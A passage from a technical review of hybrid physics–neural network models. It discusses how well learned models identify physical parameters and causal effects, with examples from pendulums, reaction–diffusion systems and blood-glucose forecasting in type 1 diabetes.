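Without any of these methods, the error in the first task was 0.020. The penalty on the network's contribution gave the best parameter estimate there, but its prediction error was almost five times that of the unrestrained model. Seeking flat minima did worse on the first two tasks, where the network's output is added to the equation and the older penalties are easy to apply, but better on the others. The true parameter value for the wind tunnel is unknown, so Takeishi compared the estimates with a value suggested by the dataset's makers.

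The contribution penalty's poor result on the Duffing oscillator probably has the same cause as the problem in the 2.6 example. The physical part of Takeishi's model contains only the linear force, so the network has to learn friction and a force proportional to the cube of the position. In the data, the cubic force is correlated with the linear one, so the network's output is smallest when the linear coefficient is biased.

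The reason flatness succeeded there is less clear. In the theory behind the method, each value of the physical parameter gets a score that combines its best possible fit with the share of network settings that fit nearly as well. If the network can compensate perfectly for any value, all values fit equally well, and only the share distinguishes their scores. That share depends on the network's architecture as well as on the oscillator. Takeishi gives a formal condition under which the correct value scores best, but does not establish when real problems meet it, and states that the method does not guarantee the correct value.

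### Separate inputs

Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2025), in *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems forecasting*, instead assume that the known and unknown parts depend on different inputs. They first train a flexible model on all the data. They then measure how its predictions depend on the known part's input by fixing that input at one value, letting the other inputs take each of their recorded values in turn, and averaging the predictions. Repeating this for many values of the fixed input gives a curve called the partial dependence. They fit the known formula to this curve, train the flexible model again on what the formula doesn't explain, and repeat the cycle.

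Their clearest example is

y = −0.5·x₀ + x₁ + noise

where the known part is a multiple of x₀, and x₀ and x₁ are strongly correlated. A regression of y on x₀ alone gives −0.5 + 2.25/2 = 0.625, which has the wrong sign. With only 50 training samples and a neural network as the flexible model, fitting the known part first gave an average error of 224% in the coefficient. Alternating between the two parts gave 187% when the network received x₀ and 16% when it did not. Partial dependence gave 26% although the network received x₀.

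For the pendulum, partial dependence fixes the angle and averages over all recorded speeds. Friction then contributes the same amount at every angle, so the curve has exactly the shape of the gravity term and the small bias of α² disappears. In the simulation of Claes and colleagues, the average squared error of the gravity term was 0.00002, compared with 0.006 for the best competing method. However, the flexible model has to make predictions for combinations of angle and speed that may never have occurred, such as a pendulum at the top of its widest swing moving at full speed.

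The method did much worse when the two parts shared their inputs. In the reaction–diffusion system, both the diffusion and the reactions depend on the chemicals' concentrations. Partial dependence gave an error in the diffusion term 140 times that of fitting both parts together without any penalty. The penalty of Yin and colleagues also increased the error, by a factor of almost 50. Claes and colleagues had not tuned the settings for this system, and they conclude that such penalties are very sensitive to their settings.

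### Testing whether the data determine the parameter

A modeller can check how many fits there are before choosing among them. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) describes two tests for differential equations that contain a neural network.

A profile likelihood tests whether the data determine a physical parameter. The modeller fixes the parameter at one value, refits everything else including the network, records the best fit, and repeats this for other values. If the fit stays equally good across the range, the data do not determine the parameter. The values whose log-likelihood is within about 1.92 of the best form an approximate 95% confidence interval. The profile would be flat for the gravity parameter when friction is unknown.

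The learned function is tested by fitting the model 100 to 200 times from different starting points and comparing the resulting functions. Wide disagreement proves that the data do not determine the function, but agreement is only weak evidence that they do, as in the case of the evapotranspiration model. The profile can also mislead. For the substance that promotes its own production and decays, the data cannot determine the decay rate, yet the profile fell at high rates, as if the data had ruled them out. Loman and Baker think the small network could not represent the steep functions needed at those rates.

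They also show what knowledge would determine the decay rate in that case. A wrong rate fits only if the network adds or subtracts a multiple of X. If biologists know that production levels off at high concentrations, the network can't do this, so only the true rate fits. If they know only that production never falls as X rises, the true rate and any higher one remain possible.

More measurements can replace such knowledge if they cover another part of the system. Loman and Baker added a second substance, which the first one produces and which controls the first one's production. The same decay rate then also appears in an equation without a network. When they measured both substances, the confidence interval for the rate became much narrower and the learned functions converged on the true one. In a model of an insect population, however, replacing a known formula with a network sharply worsened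 the estimates and the predictions of the unmeasured life stage.

In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) use identifiability to choose the size of the network. They require at least four observations per parameter and calculate a confidence interval for every weight. Then they rank the candidate networks by accuracy, size and the width of these intervals. For an oscillator with a cubic force, they selected a hybrid with 33 trainable parameters. When they trained it on one experiment, its widest confidence interval was 881% of the estimate. Splitting the same amount of data between two experiments with different starting positions reduced this to 278%, and then removing small, poorly determined weights reduced it to 84%.

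Varying the experiments is a convincing remedy because it adds information without adding an assumption. Confidence intervals for the network's weights are harder to interpret, and Loman and Baker argue that they provide little information, since different weights can represent the same function. A small network with well-determined weights may also be too simple to learn the true missing process. The estimate of the physical parameter would then include part of that process's effect, as the Q10 estimate did under dropout.

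### Learning from many systems at once

*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) trains one hybrid model on many pendulums, which differ in their gravity parameter, friction, and the strength and frequency of an outside push. The model's equation describes gravity, and its network has to represent the other three quantities as hidden variables. The model also receives a few other recordings of each pendulum, from which it can infer what the hidden variables have in common across recordings.

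Ye and colleagues prove that, under several mathematical conditions, data from enough distinct systems determine the hidden variables up to a linear transformation. With three hidden variables, each described by two statistics, the minimum is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In their simulation, the correlation between the learned and true variables passed 0.85 with seven sets of parameters and levelled off from eight.

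They compared their method with a version of APHYNITY, which they had to extend because its original form suits data from a single system. Both methods reconstructed the recorded swings fairly well, with mean squared errors of 0.029 for theirs and 0.052 for APHYNITY. When the models predicted the motion of the same pendulum from a different starting position, the errors were 0.069 for theirs and 2.37 for APHYNITY. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the system.

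Predicting from a new starting state is a harder test of the whole model, but it does not test how the model divides the dynamics between equation and network. If the network adds the same c·sin x for every pendulum and every gravity parameter rises by c, the predictions stay exactly the same from any starting state and for any number of pendulums. The theorem covers the network's hidden variables, not this division, so ruling out the shift requires another constraint, such as a range of gravity parameters that the modeller specifies in advance.

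### Which assumptions are causal claims

The table applies the methods to the two small examples, assuming unlimited data and, in the first, x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Criterion | Truth 2x + x³, physical part a·x | Truth T + 2Z, physical part θT |
|---|---|---|
| True parameter | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest network output | 2.6 | 2 |
| No overlap with the known term | 2.6 | 2 |
| Separate inputs, by partial dependence | 2.6 | 1 |
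| Flattest minimum | depends on the network | depends on the network |

Using separate inputs makes an explicit causal assumption that the unknown part does not depend on T, so T acts only through the formula when everything else is fixed. Cohrs and colleagues made the same assumption when they kept temperature out of base respiration. Partial dependence averages over the recorded values of Z at a fixed T, which is the standard way to adjust for a confounder. Like DML, it depends on the right choice of controls. The method fails on 2x + x³ because the missing process also depends on x, and a physicist could have objected to the assumption before anyone fitted the model.

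Keeping the network's output as small as possible has the same effect as making a causal assumption, although it looks like a preference for simplicity. It gives the true parameter only if the missing process is unrelated to the known term over the data. Researchers assume the same thing when they regress an outcome on a treatment without controls. Requiring that the network's output not overlap with the known term builds in this assumption more directly. The assumption is reasonable for friction in a pendulum but not for temperature and season in a forest.

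For the dynamics 2x + x³, 2.6 is a defensible linear coefficient if the goal is only a good linear summary between −1 and 1. A hybrid model with that coefficient and a network output of x³ − 0.6x matches the true dynamics everywhere, but it mispredicts the effect of changing the linear mechanism. If an engineer doubles that mechanism, the true outcome at x = 1 becomes 5, while the model predicts 5.6.

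Flatness is the hardest assumption to judge because it concerns the network, not the pendulum. An expert on pendulums could say whether friction depends on the angle, but not whether the true friction law corresponds to a flatter minimum. The good results from assuming flatness so far are a reason to try it, especially where no one can write down a simpler penalty, but a modeller can't tell from them when to trust it in a new system.

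An experiment can replace all these assumptions. For the pendulum with a spring in its hinge, small swings gave a combined coefficient of 1.6, and the penalty assigned all of it to gravity. Doubling the length of the rod, with the same weight at its end, halves the gravity term and divides the spring term by four. The coefficient falls to 0.675, below the 0.8 expected if gravity were the only force. Together, the two measurements give 1.1 for gravity and 0.5 for the spring at the original length.

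## Blood glucose: training on the known direction of treatment effects

People often know roughly how an experiment would turn out, even if nobody has measured the exact result. For example, eating more carbohydrate raises blood glucose, and injecting insulin lowers it. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) used this kind of knowledge in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* to train hybrid models for type 1 diabetes, a disease that destroys the cells that make insulin. Patients have to take insulin, and too much can lower their glucose to a dangerous level, especially around exercise.

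Records from daily life don't reliably show these effects because patients usually take insulin when they eat. Insulin doses therefore often coincide with rising glucose, and a flexible model may learn that insulin raises glucose or that food lowers it. Such a model can still forecast well as long as patients keep matching their doses to their meals.

### Four models with the same error

Suppose every patient on record takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and the true change in glucose after a meal, in mg/dL, is

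change = 4C − 30I

where C is the carbohydrate in grams and I is the insulin in units. In the records I is always C/10, so the change is simply C. But every model of the form

change = p·C − 10(p − 1)·I

also predicts C for these records, whatever the value of p. The table shows four such models. In each case the patient takes 5 units.

| Model | 50 g, as recorded | 40 g | 60 g |
|---|---|---|---|
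| p = 4 (true) | +50 | +10 | +90 |
| p = 2 | +50 | +30 | +70 |
| p = 1 | +50 | +40 | +60 |
| p = −2 | +50 | +70 | +30 |

All four models fit the records perfectly, but the one with p = −2 ranks the two unrecorded meals in the wrong order. It predicts that eating less would raise a patient's glucose.

The model with p = 1 ignores insulin. Real forecasters come close to this, according to *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025). Adding data on insulin, meals and exercise to past glucose readings typically reduces the error of half-hour forecasts by only 5% to 10%. The paper also describes a neural network that forecast glucose much more accurately than a rule-based insulin controller, but kept glucose in the target range less of the time when it was used to control insulin.

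### From simulator to black box

Zou and colleagues started from the UVA/Padova simulator and replaced more and more of it with neural networks. The simulator is a set of differential equations, with more than 30 variables, that describes how glucose and insulin move through the body. American regulators accept it as a substitute for pre-clinical trials of automatic insulin systems.

| Model | Kept from the simulator | Learned by neural networks |
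|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova | all equations | nothing in the equations |
| Latent parameters | a shortened set of equations | parameters that change over time |
| Latent parameters with closure | the same shortened set | changing parameters and a correction to the equations |
| Mechanistic neural ODE | which quantities may affect which | the equations themselves |
| Black-box neural ODE | nothing | the equations and what enters them |

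ODE stands for ordinary differential equation. They also tested four sequence models without differential equations, including an LSTM like the one in the river models.

The data came from a study of exercise in 497 adults with type 1 diabetes. Zou and colleagues kept 143 exercise sessions by 78 people who were under 40 and whose pumps did not adjust insulin automatically. The models received glucose, insulin, carbohydrate, heart rate and step counts from the four hours before exercise ended, and predicted glucose for the next 30 minutes.

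The hybrid models generally predicted better than both the full simulator and the black boxes. Zou and colleagues then gave each model three versions of a session, for example with 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate added at the end, and checked whether it predicted the highest average glucose for the right one. The more flexible hybrids made more mistakes. Most of the hybrid and black-box models did no better than guessing, which is wrong two times out of three.

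### The ranking loss

Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × prediction error + α × ranking loss

The prediction error is the usual mean squared error, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ranking counts. For each training session, the model simulates three options. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the average glucose levels that it predicts for them, the ranking loss is

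ranking loss = −log [ exp(φ·u*) / (exp(φ·u₁) + exp(φ·u₂) + exp(φ·u₃)) ]

u* is the predicted level for the option that should be highest according to physiology, and φ is a positive constant. The loss is near zero when u* is well above the other two predicted levels, and large when another option is predicted to be highest.

The options came from four sets. The first varied carbohydrate, the second varied insulin, and the third compared no change with 50 grams of carbohydrate and with 10 units of insulin. The fourth replaced the heart rate after exercise with a pattern typical of aerobic, interval or resistance training, on the assumption that more intense exercise leads to higher glucose in the short term.

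In the two-meal example with φ = 0.05, the ranking loss is 2.13 for p = −2, 0.31 for p = 1, 0.13 for p = 2 and 0.02 for the true model. Prediction error can't distinguish these models, but the ranking loss rules out the worst of them.

### Results

Zou and colleagues first tried the loss on simulated data from a single equation, dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂, where x₂ was almost exactly 1.5 times x₁. Without the ranking term, the mechanistic neural ODE and the black-box models often mixed up which input raises y and which lowers it. Adding the term with even a small α largely solved this problem.

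On the exercise data, ranking error fell as α increased for all the hybrid and black-box models, and it fell faster for the hybrids. The hybrids' prediction error stayed stable over a wide range of α, while the black-box models' prediction error was more sensitive to α. Forecasts got worse at α = 1, which removes the prediction term.

The ranking results show that the models learned the physiological assumptions used in training and applied them to new sessions, but not that those assumptions were right. Nobody observed what would have happened under the other options, so Zou and colleagues scored the models against the same assumptions.

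In a harder test, they trained the models on changes to carbohydrate or insulin alone, then tested them on 45 grams of carbohydrate combined with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. Most models improved on this test too. But the carbohydrate was the same in all three options, so a model needed only to predict lower glucose for more insulin.

Training on some wrong answers did limited damage. Zou and colleagues corrupted the correct answer in 5%, 10% or 20% of the training sets for the mechanistic neural ODE. Ranking errors rose, and at high corruption a large α raised them further, but every positive α was better than α = 0.

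A ranking of exercise types by their effect on glucose may hold on average but fail in a particular session. *Glycemic Risk Across Exercise Modalities in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* found that glucose fell most after aerobic exercise, less after interval training and least after resistance exercise, which fits the assumed order. But the differences depended on glucose before exercise, the time of day and how patients received their insulin.

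### What the order of effects leaves open

In the example, knowing that food raises glucose and insulin lowers it restricts p only to values greater than 1, which leaves infinitely many possibilities besides the true value of 4. The remaining uncertainty matters for treatment. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 100 takes 5 units of insulin and eats only 30 grams. The true model predicts a fall to 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The model with p = 2 also ranks every pair of meals correctly, but it predicts a rise to 110.

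Zou and colleagues argue that the order of the options is what matters for guiding patients, and that sleep, stress and other unrecorded influences make exact effects nearly impossible to estimate. Relying on the order is reasonable for their proposed use, choosing among options that an expert already considers safe, but it would not be enough for calculating a dose. The 30-minute forecast is also short, since most fast-acting insulin works for about four hours.

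The ranking loss also favors larger effects. In the example, a model with p = 10 fits the records perfectly and has a lower ranking loss than the true model, because it predicts a larger gap between the two meals. The loss hardly changes once the gap is large compared with 1/φ, so the learned effect size can depend on the tuning constant φ.

In *Interventional Flow Matching*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) tested the ranking loss on 100 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator. They compared it with their own method, which penalises a neural network when its local response to insulin or carbohydrate has the wrong sign or falls outside a plausible range. The table shows the error of two-hour forecasts, the average change in predicted glucose after adding 2 units of insulin or 50 grams of carbohydrate, and how often the model put the original forecast and the two altered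 forecasts in the right order. Errors and changes are in mg/dL.

| Model | Forecast error | Change from insulin | Change from carbohydrate | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ranking loss | 13.1 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 80% |
| Black-box neural ODE, ranking loss | 20.9 | 1.1 | 35.8 | 89% |
| Mechanistic neural ODE, ranking loss | 21.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 | 57% |
| Their network, no penalty | 18.3 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 0.2% |
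| Their network, with penalty | 23.9 | 7.9 | 35.2 | 92% |

The black-box neural ODE and the penalised network got the order right about equally often, but their predicted responses to insulin differed sevenfold. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues did not compare these responses with the simulator's, so the study does not show which size is right. They describe their penalty as prior knowledge, not as a guarantee that the model has identified the causal effect.

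In the shortened simulator equations, one constant describes the liver's glucose production and another describes glucose use that does not depend on insulin. Only the difference between them enters the equation for blood glucose. Raising both by the same amount therefore changes no forecast for any meal or dose, so neither glucose readings nor rankings can determine the two constants separately.

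### Less to specify than a causal graph

To draw a causal graph, the modeller would have to make a decision about every pair of variables. The five measured quantities alone make ten pairs, and there are also unmeasured causes to consider, such as stress. The ranking loss needs only the directions of three effects, those of carbohydrate, insulin and exercise, and it works even if nobody can list the confounders.

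The causal graph alone would not have been enough to learn insulin's effect in this example. The mechanistic neural ODE keeps the simulator's arrows, but an arrow from insulin to glucose doesn't show whether insulin raises or lowers glucose. Double machine learning with the right graph would also fail, because insulin predicts carbohydrate perfectly in these records.

However, a ranking requires researchers to know part of the answer in advance, whereas a graph with suitable data lets them estimate an effect whose direction and size they don't know. Knowing the direction would have helped little with respiration at Neustift, because it would have ruled out only Q10 values below 1, leaving both 1.41 and 2.82 possible.

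### Getting the size from experiments

A small experiment could separate the effects of food and insulin in this example. Suppose patients eat 20 grams more than usual at 100 randomly chosen meals, without changing their insulin, and eat as usual at 100 others. If individual glucose changes have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 5.7 mg/dL. The true difference is 80 mg/dL, so the experiment would estimate p as about 4 ± 0.6. Since the records determine the combined effect of food and insulin, we can then calculate the effect of insulin, about 30 ± 6 mg/dL per unit. The calculation assumes that the equation has the right form and that no hidden cause affects the records.

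The exercise study randomly assigned participants to aerobic, interval or resistance training, but Zou and colleagues took the order of the effects from earlier research rather than from this experiment. With 143 sessions, a direct estimate of the effects would probably have been imprecise.

When experiments are too risky, researchers can use a simulator instead. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), researchers trained a network to match a glucose simulator's output when they made the same changes inside both. The outputs typically differed by 1 to 2.5 mg/dL. The network learns the size of each effect as well as its direction, but the sizes are only as accurate as the simulator. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) raises the same objection to this kind of training in climate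 science and adds that the simulations can require a lot of computation.

In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) studied doses of the anaesthetic propofol. They froze an older drug model, based on 24 adults, and trained separate networks to correct the drug's effect and the changes that happen without the drug. A more detailed drug model supplied the true outcomes for more than 12,000 real patient profiles. A purely neural model chose doses best for patients like those in training, but the hybrid was better for older or heavier patients. The method assumes that doctors fix the dosing schedule in advance and do not adjust it to the patient's response. A trial can guarantee this, but ordinary care often cannot.

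Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, used ordinary care records but separated the questions that can be answered with them from those that can't. The question was how much weight patients would keep off if they stopped taking weight-loss drugs after six months. Cao simulated patients whose average weight loss and regain roughly matched published trials, and fitted four versions of a model that combines energy balance with a learned correction. The four versions' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points of body weight.

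Cao then corrected each estimate using the patients who had stopped. The correction adds the average difference between these patients' actual and predicted values, giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to stop. The standard deviation fell to 0.03 points, and all four estimates were within about 0.04 points of the truth. As with double machine learning, this works only if the records contain every confounder.

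About a tenth of the simulated patients had lost a lot of weight without side effects and never stopped treatment, so there were no data on such patients stopping that could be used for a correction. For them, Cao reports a range that depends on how far the truth may depart from the energy-balance equations. With no further assumptions about the patients' characteristics, the range was 2.2 to 3.0 points wide and almost always contained the true value of 5.7. A trial that randomly assigned some of these patients to stop would narrow the range without relying on the equations.
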